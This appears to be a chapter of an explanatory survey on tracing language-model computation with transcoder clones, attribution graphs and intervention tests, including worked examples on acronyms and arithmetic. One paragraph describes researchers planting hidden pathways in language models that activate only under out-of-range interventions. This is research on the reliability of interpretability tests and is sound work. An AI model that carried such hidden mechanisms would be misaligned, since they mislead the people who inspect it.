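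Bushnaq and colleagues used a later form of this measure, called pretraining compute recovered. It is the share of the original's training compute that had been used when the original's loss matched the readable model's. Their readable model splits the original's weight matrices into thousands of simple pieces rather than using transcoders, and it tries to use only the few pieces that matter for each token. With all the pieces active, the loss was 2.72 compared with the original's 2.71, yet only 82.4% of the compute was recovered. When they kept only pieces with an importance score above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 3.02 and the share fell to 8.0%. Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so even a small increase in loss can mean a large drop in the compute recovered.

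The measure requires a record of the original's loss throughout training, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that comparing clones of two different originals is also valid only if both originals were trained about equally efficiently. They knew of only one other method with a published figure, the GPT-4 SAE, so researchers can't yet use the measure to rank clones.

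### Correcting the clone for one prompt

A clone that gives a different answer from the original can't show how the original reached its answer, so researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) run the original on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the input and output of every MLP layer. They then build a model that treats some of these values as constants.

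Normalisation rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. A common version divides the vector by its root mean square, the square root of the average of its squared entries, so each coordinate of the result depends on every coordinate of the original vector. For the vector (3.1, 0.8), the denominator is about 2.26, and the second coordinate becomes 0.35. If a change in an earlier feature lowered the first coordinate to 1.1, the denominator would drop to 0.96 and the second coordinate would rise to 0.83, even though the feature hadn't written to it. Freezing the denominator at 2.26 keeps the second coordinate at 0.35.

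Researchers similarly freeze the attention patterns, so the local model mixes information between positions in the same proportions as the original model did on the prompt. With both the patterns and the denominators fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and a few constants, so researchers can calculate each contribution exactly. However, they can't use the local model to explain why attention drew on particular positions.

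The last step is to add back the reconstruction errors. Researchers give each transcoder the input that its MLP layer received in the original, and subtract the prediction from the layer's true output. In the worked example, the prediction is (2, 0) and the true output is (2.1, 0.3), so the error is (0.1, 0.3). The local model adds the error to the prediction as a constant:

(2, 0) + (0.1, 0.3) = (2.1, 0.3)

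The next layer now receives (3.1, 0.8), as it does in the original, and feature C fires. Each MLP layer needs an error vector at every token position. The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers, so a 20-token prompt requires 340 error vectors. With all of them added, every layer receives the same input as in the original, and the final logits are identical. Changing one word of the prompt would change the patterns, the denominators and the errors, so the researchers would have to build a new local model.

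### What the exact match is worth

The exact match is no evidence that the clone works as the original does, because any transcoder would produce it. If *y* is the true output and *ŷ* the prediction, the local model computes

*ŷ* + (*y* − *ŷ*) = *y*

whatever *ŷ* is. Had the transcoder predicted (−7, 40), the error would have been (9.1, −39.7) and the total would still have been (2.1, 0.3). A transcoder with no active features would leave the whole output to the error term. The local model would then reproduce the original's answer perfectly and explain none of the work of the MLP layers.

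Agreement between outputs is therefore informative only if researchers measure it without the error terms. This is another reason for caution about the 98.7% figure. Mao and colleagues traced answers with local replacement models, but they don't specify whether the clone in their agreement test included the error terms. If it did, near-perfect agreement was guaranteed, and divergences as small as 0.0004 could be little more than rounding.

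The local model's output can differ from the original's as soon as something changes. Suppose researchers lower the second coordinate of the layer's input from 0.5 to 0, and the second coordinate of the original's MLP output falls from 0.3 to 0 as a result. The local model still adds 0.3, because that amount came from a fixed error and not from a feature that could change with the input. Ameisen and colleagues liken the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges from it further away. This slightly overstates the local model's accuracy, because even a straight-line Taylor approximation has the same slope as the function at that point, whereas the local model is only guaranteed to have the same value. Even a slight change could therefore affect the two models differently, so researchers have to test such changes in the original.

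## Tracing an answer through the clone

To trace an answer, researchers draw an attribution graph of the local replacement model, the version of the clone corrected for one prompt. The graph shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the token the model chose. Ameisen and colleagues explain the method with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The organisation is made up, so the model presumably had to build the acronym from the words in the prompt, and the graph should show how.

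### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node. An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt, such as "Digital", and holds the vector that the model looks up for it. A feature node stands for one feature at one token position, so a feature that fires on three tokens has three nodes. An error node stands for whatever the transcoders missed at one layer and position. It feeds into later nodes but has no inputs, so a trace that reaches it stops there. An output node stands for the logit of a possible next token.

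An edge runs from a source node to a target node that the source affects directly. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*,

edge weight = *a*ₛ · *w*(*s*→*t*)

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w*(*s*→*t*) is the amount the target receives per unit of that activation. Researchers calculate the second factor from the vectors that the two features write and read:

*w*(*s*→*t*) = Σₗ *e*ₜ · (*J*ₗ*d*ₗ)

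The vector *d*ₗ is what the source writes at layer *l* per unit of activation, and *e*ₜ is the direction the target reads. The sum covers every layer where the source writes before the target reads. For a PLT feature, this is a single layer.

The Jacobian matrix *J*ₗ converts a vector written at the source's position into the vector that arrives at the target's position. It adds up all the routes through the residual stream and through attention heads, the units of an attention layer that each have their own attention pattern. It leaves out routes through other MLP layers because the features that replace those layers have their own nodes.

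Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and writes (1, 0) per unit of activation, and the target sits at the same position a few layers later. The residual stream carries (1, 0) forward unchanged. An attention head between them attends to this position with a weight of 0.5 and turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so it adds (0, 0.5), and the target gets (1, 0.5) in total. If the target reads the direction (0.2, 0.6), it receives 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 per unit of source activation, and the edge weight is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A target at a later token position would receive only what attention carried there.

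Because the local model freezes the attention patterns and normalisation denominators, the Jacobian doesn't depend on how strongly the source fires. Doubling the source's activation therefore doubles the edge weight, and a feature's total input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If the target above also receives 0.4 from a token and −0.1 from an error node, its input is 1 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3. If its threshold is 0.9, the input exceeds it and the feature's activation is also 1.3.

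The sum accounts for the activation on this prompt, but removing a source doesn't always reduce the target's activation by the edge weight. Without the source feature, the target's input would be 0.3, which is below the threshold, so its activation would fall from 1.3 to 0, even though the edge weight is only 1.

Edges can also be negative. When the 18-layer model completed a sentence about Michael Jordan's sport, features related to basketball had positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative ones to "football".

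Researchers find the edges by working backward through the network. One backward pass from a target calculates how the target's input depends on everything before it, which gives the weights of all the edges into that target. Long prompts take a lot of computation because each active feature needs its own pass. To save time, researchers can start at the output, trace back from the most influential features first, and stop early. Hanna and Ameisen stopped after the top 7,500 features.

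### Influence over all paths

A feature with a weak direct edge to the output can still matter a great deal if it activates other features that affect the output. To capture this indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge weight with its absolute value and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node, so that the weights into each node sum to 1. They put these weights in a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

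The strength of a path is the product of the normalised edges along it. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the total strength of all two-edge paths between each pair of nodes, *A*³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. Adding them up gives the influence matrix:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. The series ends because edges only run forward through the network, so no path can loop.

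Consider a graph with one token, one error node, two features and one output:

| Target | Normalised inputs |
|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1.0 from the token |
| Feature 2 | 0.6 from feature 1, 0.4 from the error node |
| Output | 0.3 from feature 1, 0.7 from feature 2 |

Two paths lead from the token to the output. The path through feature 1 alone has a strength of 1 × 0.3 = 0.30, and the path through both features has a strength of 1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The token's influence on the output is therefore 0.72. The error node has only one path, through feature 2, so its influence is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The two influences add up to 1 because every path traced back from the output ends at either a token or an error node.

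Influence does not distinguish positive effects from negative ones. If a feature receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is 1, but the sources count for 56% and 44% of its input. A node with high influence may therefore have made the answer less likely, and researchers have to check the original edge weights to find out. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero, which removes opposing contributions from the calculation.

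### How much of the answer runs through features

Every trace attributes part of the answer to error nodes, and two scores measure how much. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths that contain only features. In the example, this score is 0.72, which is the token's influence.

The completeness score looks at each node separately. For every node with inputs, researchers find the share that doesn't come from error nodes, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Feature 1 has a share of 1 and an influence of 0.72. Feature 2 has a share of 0.6 and an influence of 0.70. The output has a share of 1, and counts with a weight of 1 if we treat it as Ameisen and colleagues do when they prune edges:

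(0.72 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.6 + 1 × 1) / (0.72 + 0.70 + 1) = 2.14 / 2.42 ≈ 0.88

Completeness is less strict than the replacement score because it counts the part of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. Suppose a chain starts at a token, and every later node, including the output, gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90 however long the chain is. The replacement score falls as the chain gets longer, because each edge loses a tenth of what remains from the token. It is 0.9³ = 0.73 for three edges and 0.9⁷ = 0.48 for seven.

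This difference helps explain how CLTs compare with PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues built separate graphs from 10 million CLT features and 10 million PLT features. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was almost the same (0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the PLTs), but the replacement score was 0.61 for the CLT and 0.37 for the PLTs. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path from a token to the output was 2.3 edges long with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs.

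If each step kept the share given by the completeness score, 2.3 steps at 0.80 would leave 0.60 and 3.7 steps at 0.78 would leave 0.40, which are close to the actual replacement scores. The estimate is rough and combines two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mostly from taking fewer steps rather than from explaining each step better.

The Copenhagen prompt shows where the extra steps come from. The PLT graph contained a chain of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The CLT replaced this chain with features in layer 1. Such chains may exist because the residual stream tends to grow across layers, so the model has to keep strengthening a piece of information for it to remain noticeable. Collapsing the chain makes the graph easier to read and prevents one missing feature from cutting off the trace halfway, but the shorter path may not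 follow the original model's order of steps.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, but Zhuo and colleagues scored their four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts. Cross-Layer TopK came first, with an average replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902. The JumpReLU version had the second-best replacement score, 0.589, despite its poor reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gave influence more paths. Using more features can thus raise a clone's score, but it also makes the graph harder to read.

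*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that both scores also rose as conversations grew from two turns to six. The graphs covered 300 conversations and were built from SAE features averaged over each turn. Longer conversations may score higher because they spread the computation over more features, but the cause is unknown, so a high score on a long text may not mean a better explanation.

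### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Most of them hardly affect the answer, so researchers prune the graph in two steps. They first rank the nodes by influence on the output and keep the smallest set that accounts for 80% of the total. They then score each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically keeps about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

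An earlier method from Dunefsky and colleagues extended a set of paths one step at a time, kept only the strongest few at each step, and finally merged them, without building the full graph. This takes less computation, but it can miss a feature that affects the answer through many weak paths but no strong one. Measuring influence over all paths would still detect such a feature.

Pruning makes a graph look simpler than the computation was. In the small example, the token and the two features account for 88% of the total influence, so an 80% threshold would remove the error node. The pruned graph would then show no error nodes, although 28% of the influence on the output came from the one removed. Researchers therefore calculate a pruned graph's scores as if everything they removed were error. Lindsey and colleagues do this by adding the output of each removed feature to the error node at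 the same layer and position.

Ameisen and colleagues show the trade-off on another acronym, for the "International Advanced Security Group":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut removes 99 of the 236 nodes, with a loss of 0.04. Going from the remaining 137 nodes to 55 loses another 0.13. Few people could keep track of 236 nodes, so the default leaves out a good deal of the explanation to make the graph readable. A feature missing from the pruned graph may have been present in the full one, so it is worth checking the threshold before concluding that the feature played no part.

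### From features to an explanation

A person still has to work out what the remaining nodes mean. Features in early layers are usually the easiest to label because many respond to a particular word. Many features in late layers are also easy because they promote a particular token, and researchers label these "say X". For the more abstract features in the middle layers, researchers look at the passages that activate them, the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

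They then group features that play the same role on the prompt into supernodes. For example, three features fire on "Digital" in the acronym prompt, each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter here because only the initial D is relevant. All three features also have positive edges to the same later nodes. Features in a supernode should generally promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.

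Features often need to be grouped because they are narrower than the concepts people use. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, but found none. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the CLT grew. The clone had several features where a single "say during" feature would have made the graph simpler.

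With the features grouped, the route to "DAG" is fairly easy to follow. The model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, represents capitals with a special marker, so the model actually has to produce the lowercase token "dag" after "n". Three main paths lead there:

- Features for "Digital" activate "say D_" features, which promote tokens with D in first place.
- Features for "Analytics" activate a "say _A" feature, which promotes tokens with A in second place.
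- Features for "Group" activate features that promote tokens with G in third place.

Attention carries the information from each word to the end of the prompt, where these features fire. "Digital" and "Analytics" both contribute to "say DA_" features in layer 13 and later. These help activate "say DAG" features, also in those layers, which raise the logit of the final token. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the logit, carried by attention alone, that bypasses these intermediate steps. Other features detect that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym has begun with N, and these also contribute to the output "DAG".

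The word "National" has very little influence, even though the model must account for its N already being there. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, and the graph treats the attention pattern as given. A low influence score therefore doesn't prove that a word was unimportant.

The final diagram depends on the researcher's judgment. The researcher may include a polysemantic feature if one of its meanings fits. The supernode for Michael Jordan, for example, contains a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player. Diagrams also leave out features that the model needs but that seem uninteresting, such as those that detect a maths problem. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their diagrams, so a replacement score of 0.61 for a full graph is weak evidence about the diagram drawn from it. According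 to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the public interface on Neuronpedia, a website for inspecting the insides of language models, does calculate both scores while giving credit only to the features that the user has grouped.

### Open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released software that lets anyone make these graphs for models with public parameters. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme with the software library, and Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, with the web interface. In their review later that year, Lindsey and colleagues counted more than 7,000 graphs made on the website.

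*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a library in which the user chooses a model and a set of transcoders, then enters a prompt. By default, the program traces the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability. It then prunes the resulting graph and opens an interactive page where the user can click on a feature, see the passages that activate it, label it and group it with others. The user can also change a feature's strength and see how the model's output changes.

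The library doesn't train transcoders, so it can trace only models that already have them. Hanna and colleagues supported models with up to 14 billion parameters, and PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page now lists transcoders for models with up to 27 billion. The smallest setups run on free cloud hardware because the library keeps most of the transcoders' parameters on disk until they're needed. An update from Neuronpedia (2026) added graphs that also trace attention.

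### Automated reading

These tools can produce a graph much faster than a person can interpret it. Grouping and labelling the features of one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar output vectors or similar connections, but no method gave them all the groups they needed.

Language models now do this work fairly well on simple prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature from five passages and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. The model then sorted the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or dropped groups where necessary. This cost about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with about 585 features.

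Patel and colleagues compared automatic supernodes with human ones, using 15 existing human-annotated graphs of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. In one test, a language model read the description of a supernode and had to pick out its one member from ten feature descriptions. It succeeded 80.8% of the time with automatic supernodes made from the top 50 features and 66.6% of the time with human supernodes. In a second test, it had to decide which five of ten passages activated a feature in the supernode. It scored 81.7% with the automatic supernodes and 81.8% with the human ones.

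The first test probably favours the automatic groups because GPT-5 mini formed them from feature descriptions, and the test uses descriptions to identify their members. A person may instead group features that look different but play the same part on a given prompt. The second test partly avoids this problem because it uses the passages themselves, and the automatic groups had no advantage there.

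Patel and colleagues also tested the method on 100 questions that require an intermediate step. For example, when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model would be expected to identify Texas before answering "Austin". The method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. In two others, the graph contained a suitable feature that the method had failed to group, and in one the pruned graph had no such feature. The test conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which concept should be there. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show structure that earlier work had found.

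One weakness of the method is that it looks only at descriptions and ignores each feature's layer and position, and the edges between features. Other methods group units by what they do. *ADAG* (2026) presents a system that clusters neurons by which tokens activate them and which outputs they affect. The paper compares the system's written descriptions with an expert's for hand-made groups from a graph about Texas. A language model judged the system's descriptions about as good as the expert's at explaining what activated a group, and much better at explaining the group's effects. However, the system's descriptions were the best of 20 attempts, which gave it an advantage over the expert. The probe-prompting method groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts.

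Researchers can also use a graph without working out what its features mean. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a classifier that checks a model's written reasoning using statistics of the graph, such as the number of active features, how densely they are connected and how much influence comes from error nodes. Faulty reasoning may produce a different pattern from sound reasoning, such as a fragmented graph with few edges. The classifier could flag a doubtful step, but someone would still have to read the graph to learn what went wrong.

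When annotation takes few resources, researchers can search for behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, reviewed the top ten themselves, and considered two worth reporting. In one, Gemma continued "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and when the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, and highways often follow rivers, so these associations could also have activated the features. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need to change the river features and see whether the model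 still wrote "Fork" and what came after it.

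## Testing the trace in the original model

A graph traced through a clone can't show on its own whether Gemma's river features helped it write "Fork". Neel Nanda's objection, which Heaven reported in MIT Technology Review, applies to any such graph: it gives researchers direct information only about the clone. Cammarata has a related complaint about trained decompositions in general, that researchers keep improving the second model while "usually ignoring the original".

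Researchers usually reply that a graph is a hypothesis, which they test by changing features inside the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) illustrates this with the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, for which the graph showed "Texas" features leading to "Austin". When Anthropic researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features inside the original model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it answered "Sacramento". The clone had predicted this effect. A clone that misrepresented the original's computation would tend to predict effects that do not appear in the original.

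Šekrst and Geld conclude that the problem is "reduced and not removed", because the features that researchers change still belong to the transcoder. Pushing Haiku in the clone's "Texas" direction has the predicted effect, but that direction may not be a single unit in Haiku's own computation.

### Changing a feature inside the original

Researchers first run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and the output of every MLP layer. They then pick a supernode, usually one that the graph shows to be important, and a range of layers in which to change what its features write. For a feature with activation *a*, they replace the recorded output *y*ₗ of each layer in the range with

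*y*ₗ + (*M* − 1) · *a* · *d*ₗ

where *d*ₗ is what the feature writes to layer *l* per unit of activation. Setting *M* to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to −1 reverses it. In the earlier worked example, feature A had an activation of 1 and wrote (2, 0), and the MLP layer's output was (2.1, 0.3). Removing A leaves (0.1, 0.3), while reversing it gives (−1.9, 0.3).

The original model then runs from the end of the range with its own MLP layers. Researchers use the clone's encoders to measure how active the later features are and compare the output probabilities with those of the unchanged run. If the graph is right, the features that depend on the supernode should weaken, and features on other paths should hardly change.

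The test keeps attention patterns fixed at their values from the unchanged run, as the graph does, so it doesn't measure any effect a feature has by redirecting attention.

Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed features because setting them to zero often had too little effect on the answer. They suspect that an intervention captures only part of the mechanism, even when the features play the role shown in the graph. When they added a feature that was absent from a prompt, they often had to make it much stronger than normal.

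In the acronym example, reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its letter, and reversing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_". In the sentence about Michael Jordan, suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" features greatly affected the "basketball" logit but had less effect on the other group of features. This fits the graph, where the two groups lie on parallel paths.

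### Why cross-layer features are easy to count twice

If we run the original model from the start and subtract a CLT feature's contribution at each layer, we can remove more than the feature contributed. Suppose layer 2 of the original writes one unit in some direction, and layer 3 responds by writing another. The CLT may represent both with a single layer 1 feature that writes one unit to each layer.

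Subtracting one unit from layer 2's output leaves zero. Layer 3 then has nothing to respond to, so it also writes zero, but the researchers still subtract the feature's contribution there and get −1. They have removed three units instead of two. Over more layers, the excess can grow much larger.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They calculate the changed MLP outputs from the unchanged run and hold the layers in the range at these values. In the example, layers 2 and 3 are both held at zero, so the patch removes exactly two units. Layer 3 can't respond to the change in layer 2 because its output is fixed.

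The drawback is that researchers have to choose where the range ends. If it extends to the last layer, every MLP output is fixed and the test doesn't measure how the original model responds. A shorter range can still overwrite effects that researchers want to see. For example, the "Analytics" features mostly act on the "dag" logit through features in layer 13 and later. A patch that covers those layers prevents the later features from responding, so suppressing the "Analytics" features appears to have a weaker effect than it would with a range that ended earlier.

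Iterative patching is an alternative that recalculates the features within the range as the change passes through it. This method includes the knock-on effects, at least as the clone represents them, but it requires encoding and decoding features repeatedly, and the errors can cascade. It also tests a particular edge less precisely.

Constrained patching can also guarantee that an edge appears confirmed. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the product of the same vectors that gave the edge its weight. If the patch ends at the layer where the target feature reads its input, the target has to change as the graph predicts. Suppose that in the graph, feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Suppressing A then weakens B "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, so the test is whether C also weakens and the token becomes less likely.

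### Testing a sum: 36 + 59

Arithmetic is a good test case because researchers can see exactly when a feature fires. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and plotted each active feature's response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The plots showed features for a number's last digit, for its approximate size and for particular combinations.

According to the graph, Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum along separate paths. On the last-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates "the sum ends in 5". On other paths, features for "about 30" and "about 59" lead to "the sum is about 92". The paths meet in features for 95, a number near 92 that ends in 5.

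The combination features are there for a mathematical reason. A feature's input is a sum of contributions, so if it reads the two numbers directly, its input for *a* + *b* has the form *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*), plus a constant. It follows that

input(1 + 4) + input(2 + 3) = input(1 + 3) + input(2 + 4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs on the left are both above the threshold, so at least one on the right must be too. It would then also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Features for particular pairs, which work like entries in an addition table, supply the missing step.

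Ameisen and colleagues then reversed each supernode in Haiku. Reversing the last-digit features of either number suppressed the whole last-digit path and left "about 92" mostly intact. Reversing the approximate-size features did the opposite. Both results are evidence that the paths are separate, as the graph shows them.

The answers themselves are harder to explain. With the "ends in 6" features reversed, Haiku confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if Haiku had used the remaining 9 twice. But reversing the "ends in 9" features gave 91, when the same reasoning would give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns. The graph correctly predicted both times that the last digit would change while the size stayed about right, but it didn't predict what the new digit would be.

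An intervention on one sum also cannot confirm a feature's label. The researchers at first thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, because they had looked only at passages that activated it. It actually responds to the combination of 6 and 9 in the ones place. Under either label, suppressing the feature should disturb the final 5 in the answer to 36 + 59. Testing a sum such as 37 + 58 would distinguish the two labels, because its answer ends in 5 but neither number has a 6 or a 9 in the ones place.

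### How often the predictions hold

Case studies can't show how reliable graphs are in general, so Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature, one at a time, on 20 prompts. They first measured how far each removal shifted the output probabilities. A feature's influence over all paths predicted the shift better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

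They then compared each feature's influence on later features in the graph with the actual effect of removing it, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72. This correlation compares rankings, so it would be 1 if the graph ranked all the effects in the right order and about 0 if its order were unrelated to the real one. The graphs were therefore fairly good at predicting which effects would be large, but the correlation doesn't measure whether they predicted the sizes correctly or reflect whether an effect was positive or negative. Some pairs also probably agreed automatically, since the test includes direct effects.

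*DifFRACT* (2026) reports a similar test on FLUX.1 schnell, an open image-generation model that processes the text prompt and the image in two connected streams. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers removed the 30 most influential features one at a time from the original model and measured the effect on the other features. The correlation between predicted influence and measured effect averaged 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features, but individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. Features with similar predicted influence sometimes had effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

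Another test disturbs the original and the local replacement model in the same way and compares the changes in their residual streams. One layer later, Ameisen and colleagues found a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means that the two changes point about 37° apart. If they are equally long, the error is

1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4

so at this point the clone seems to get the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in its direction. The 0.8 is a fairly favourable figure. Across different layers and ways of disturbing the models, the best clone of the 18-layer model had cosines between about 0.6 and 0.8 after one layer.

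The match gets worse with each layer. The direction drifts gradually, but the size can become very inaccurate, especially in larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalisation denominators are frozen, whereas in the original model they can grow and limit the effect of a disturbance. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines to CLTs and a smaller error after one layer, but in the largest ones the errors built up slightly faster.

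A graph is therefore a better guide to a feature's effect over the next few layers than to its eventual effect on the answer. The case studies succeeded on much less demanding tests, so their success does not contradict this.

### How much a successful test proves

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes calling an attribution faithful if its scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues tested a small family of interventions with a wide tolerance. They typically changed whole supernodes and checked only whether later features and logits moved in the right direction. Their graphs make much finer predictions about the effect of any one feature, at any layer, on any other.

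They also tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect, so their results overstate what a typical range would show. They could choose the strength of the change as well. Reversing "say _A" had little effect on the acronym, but multiplying its activation by −5 did affect it. A reasonable explanation is that this supernode has only one feature and acts indirectly, while "say D_" has six features. But if researchers can keep increasing the strength until they see an effect, a weak effect at lower strength is little evidence against the graph. Other parts of the model may also compensate for the change, so the effect can be weak even when the graph is right.

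Changing several features at once also leaves open whether other features would have worked just as well. *DifFRACT* includes a control for this. FLUX tends to paint stop signs red even when the prompt asks for white, and the researchers tried to correct this and similar errors by suppressing a "red" feature. Suppressing it alone gave the requested colour in 56.2% of images. Adding three features chosen from the attribution graph raised this to 82.1%, but adding three that often fire together with the "red" feature gave 76.7%, and the difference could easily be chance. The graph's features destroyed the object in fewer images, 13.8% compared with 21.7%. Without this control, the rise from 56.2% to 82.1% would have looked like much stronger evidence for the graph.

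An intervention can also produce the expected answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often put a network into states that natural inputs don't produce, and that such states can activate hidden pathways. Reversing a transcoder feature carries this risk because it makes the feature's activation negative, which no prompt ever does.

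To study this problem, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. The researchers then switched the pathways off to see which interventions had depended on them. In one task, the intervention was supposed to change whether the model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". When they used a method that trains the intervention to produce the desired answer, and the more detectable kinds of pathway were present during training, 81–100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. Checking how unusual the changed activations looked did little to distinguish these successes from the others.

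Without planted pathways, the problem was much rarer. In GPT-2 and the two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on individual neurons leaving their normal range. But when Liu and Chen barred the trained method from using the directions that carried the genuine signal in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on activity outside the normal range. They didn't test transcoder features, and supernode patches aren't trained to produce an answer. Still, choosing a patch's layer range and strength by their effect is a mild form of the same optimisation, which gives researchers some reason to fix both in advance.

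### Predicting which features steer the answer

A feature can be active on a prompt and have a label that fits without affecting the answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) stresses that only an intervention can show whether a feature contributes. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes that features trained for reconstruction need not be useful for steering (changing a model's behaviour by changing its features). Researchers can't test millions of features on every prompt, so several groups have looked for ways to predict which ones will affect the answer.

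In May 2026, Anthropic described two CLT features that both fired on "green" when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. They activated on similar passages and promoted similar tokens, but only suppressing the second changed the answer, from "Green" to "Red". Their effects differed because the first mostly fed later features for hexadecimal colour codes, while the second fed later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked the model for the hex value of green, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

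Connection strengths by themselves are a poor guide, because millions of features share the residual stream and many overlap by accident. The researchers therefore weighted the fixed connection *V* between a source *s* and a target *t* by how active the two are together on ordinary text:

weighted connection = *V* · mean(*a*ₛ*a*ₜ) / mean(*a*ₜ)

A connection between features that never fire together then counts for nothing, however strong it is.

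To see whether this helped more generally, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer on a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to change it. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when it saw only the activating passages. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes gave 0.446, adding the later features instead gave 0.381, and adding both gave 0.355. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 puts the right feature between second and third place. In this small sample, connections helped identify the right feature, but not reliably enough to replace the intervention.

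Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured whether steering with each of 300 sparse autoencoder features in four models shifted the logits in the same direction across contexts, and how many later features it disturbed. Simple statistics gathered before steering predicted both to some extent, but the best predictor differed between models. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how similar a feature's direction was to those of other features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the strength of a feature's direct effect on the logits best predicted how many later features it would disturb.

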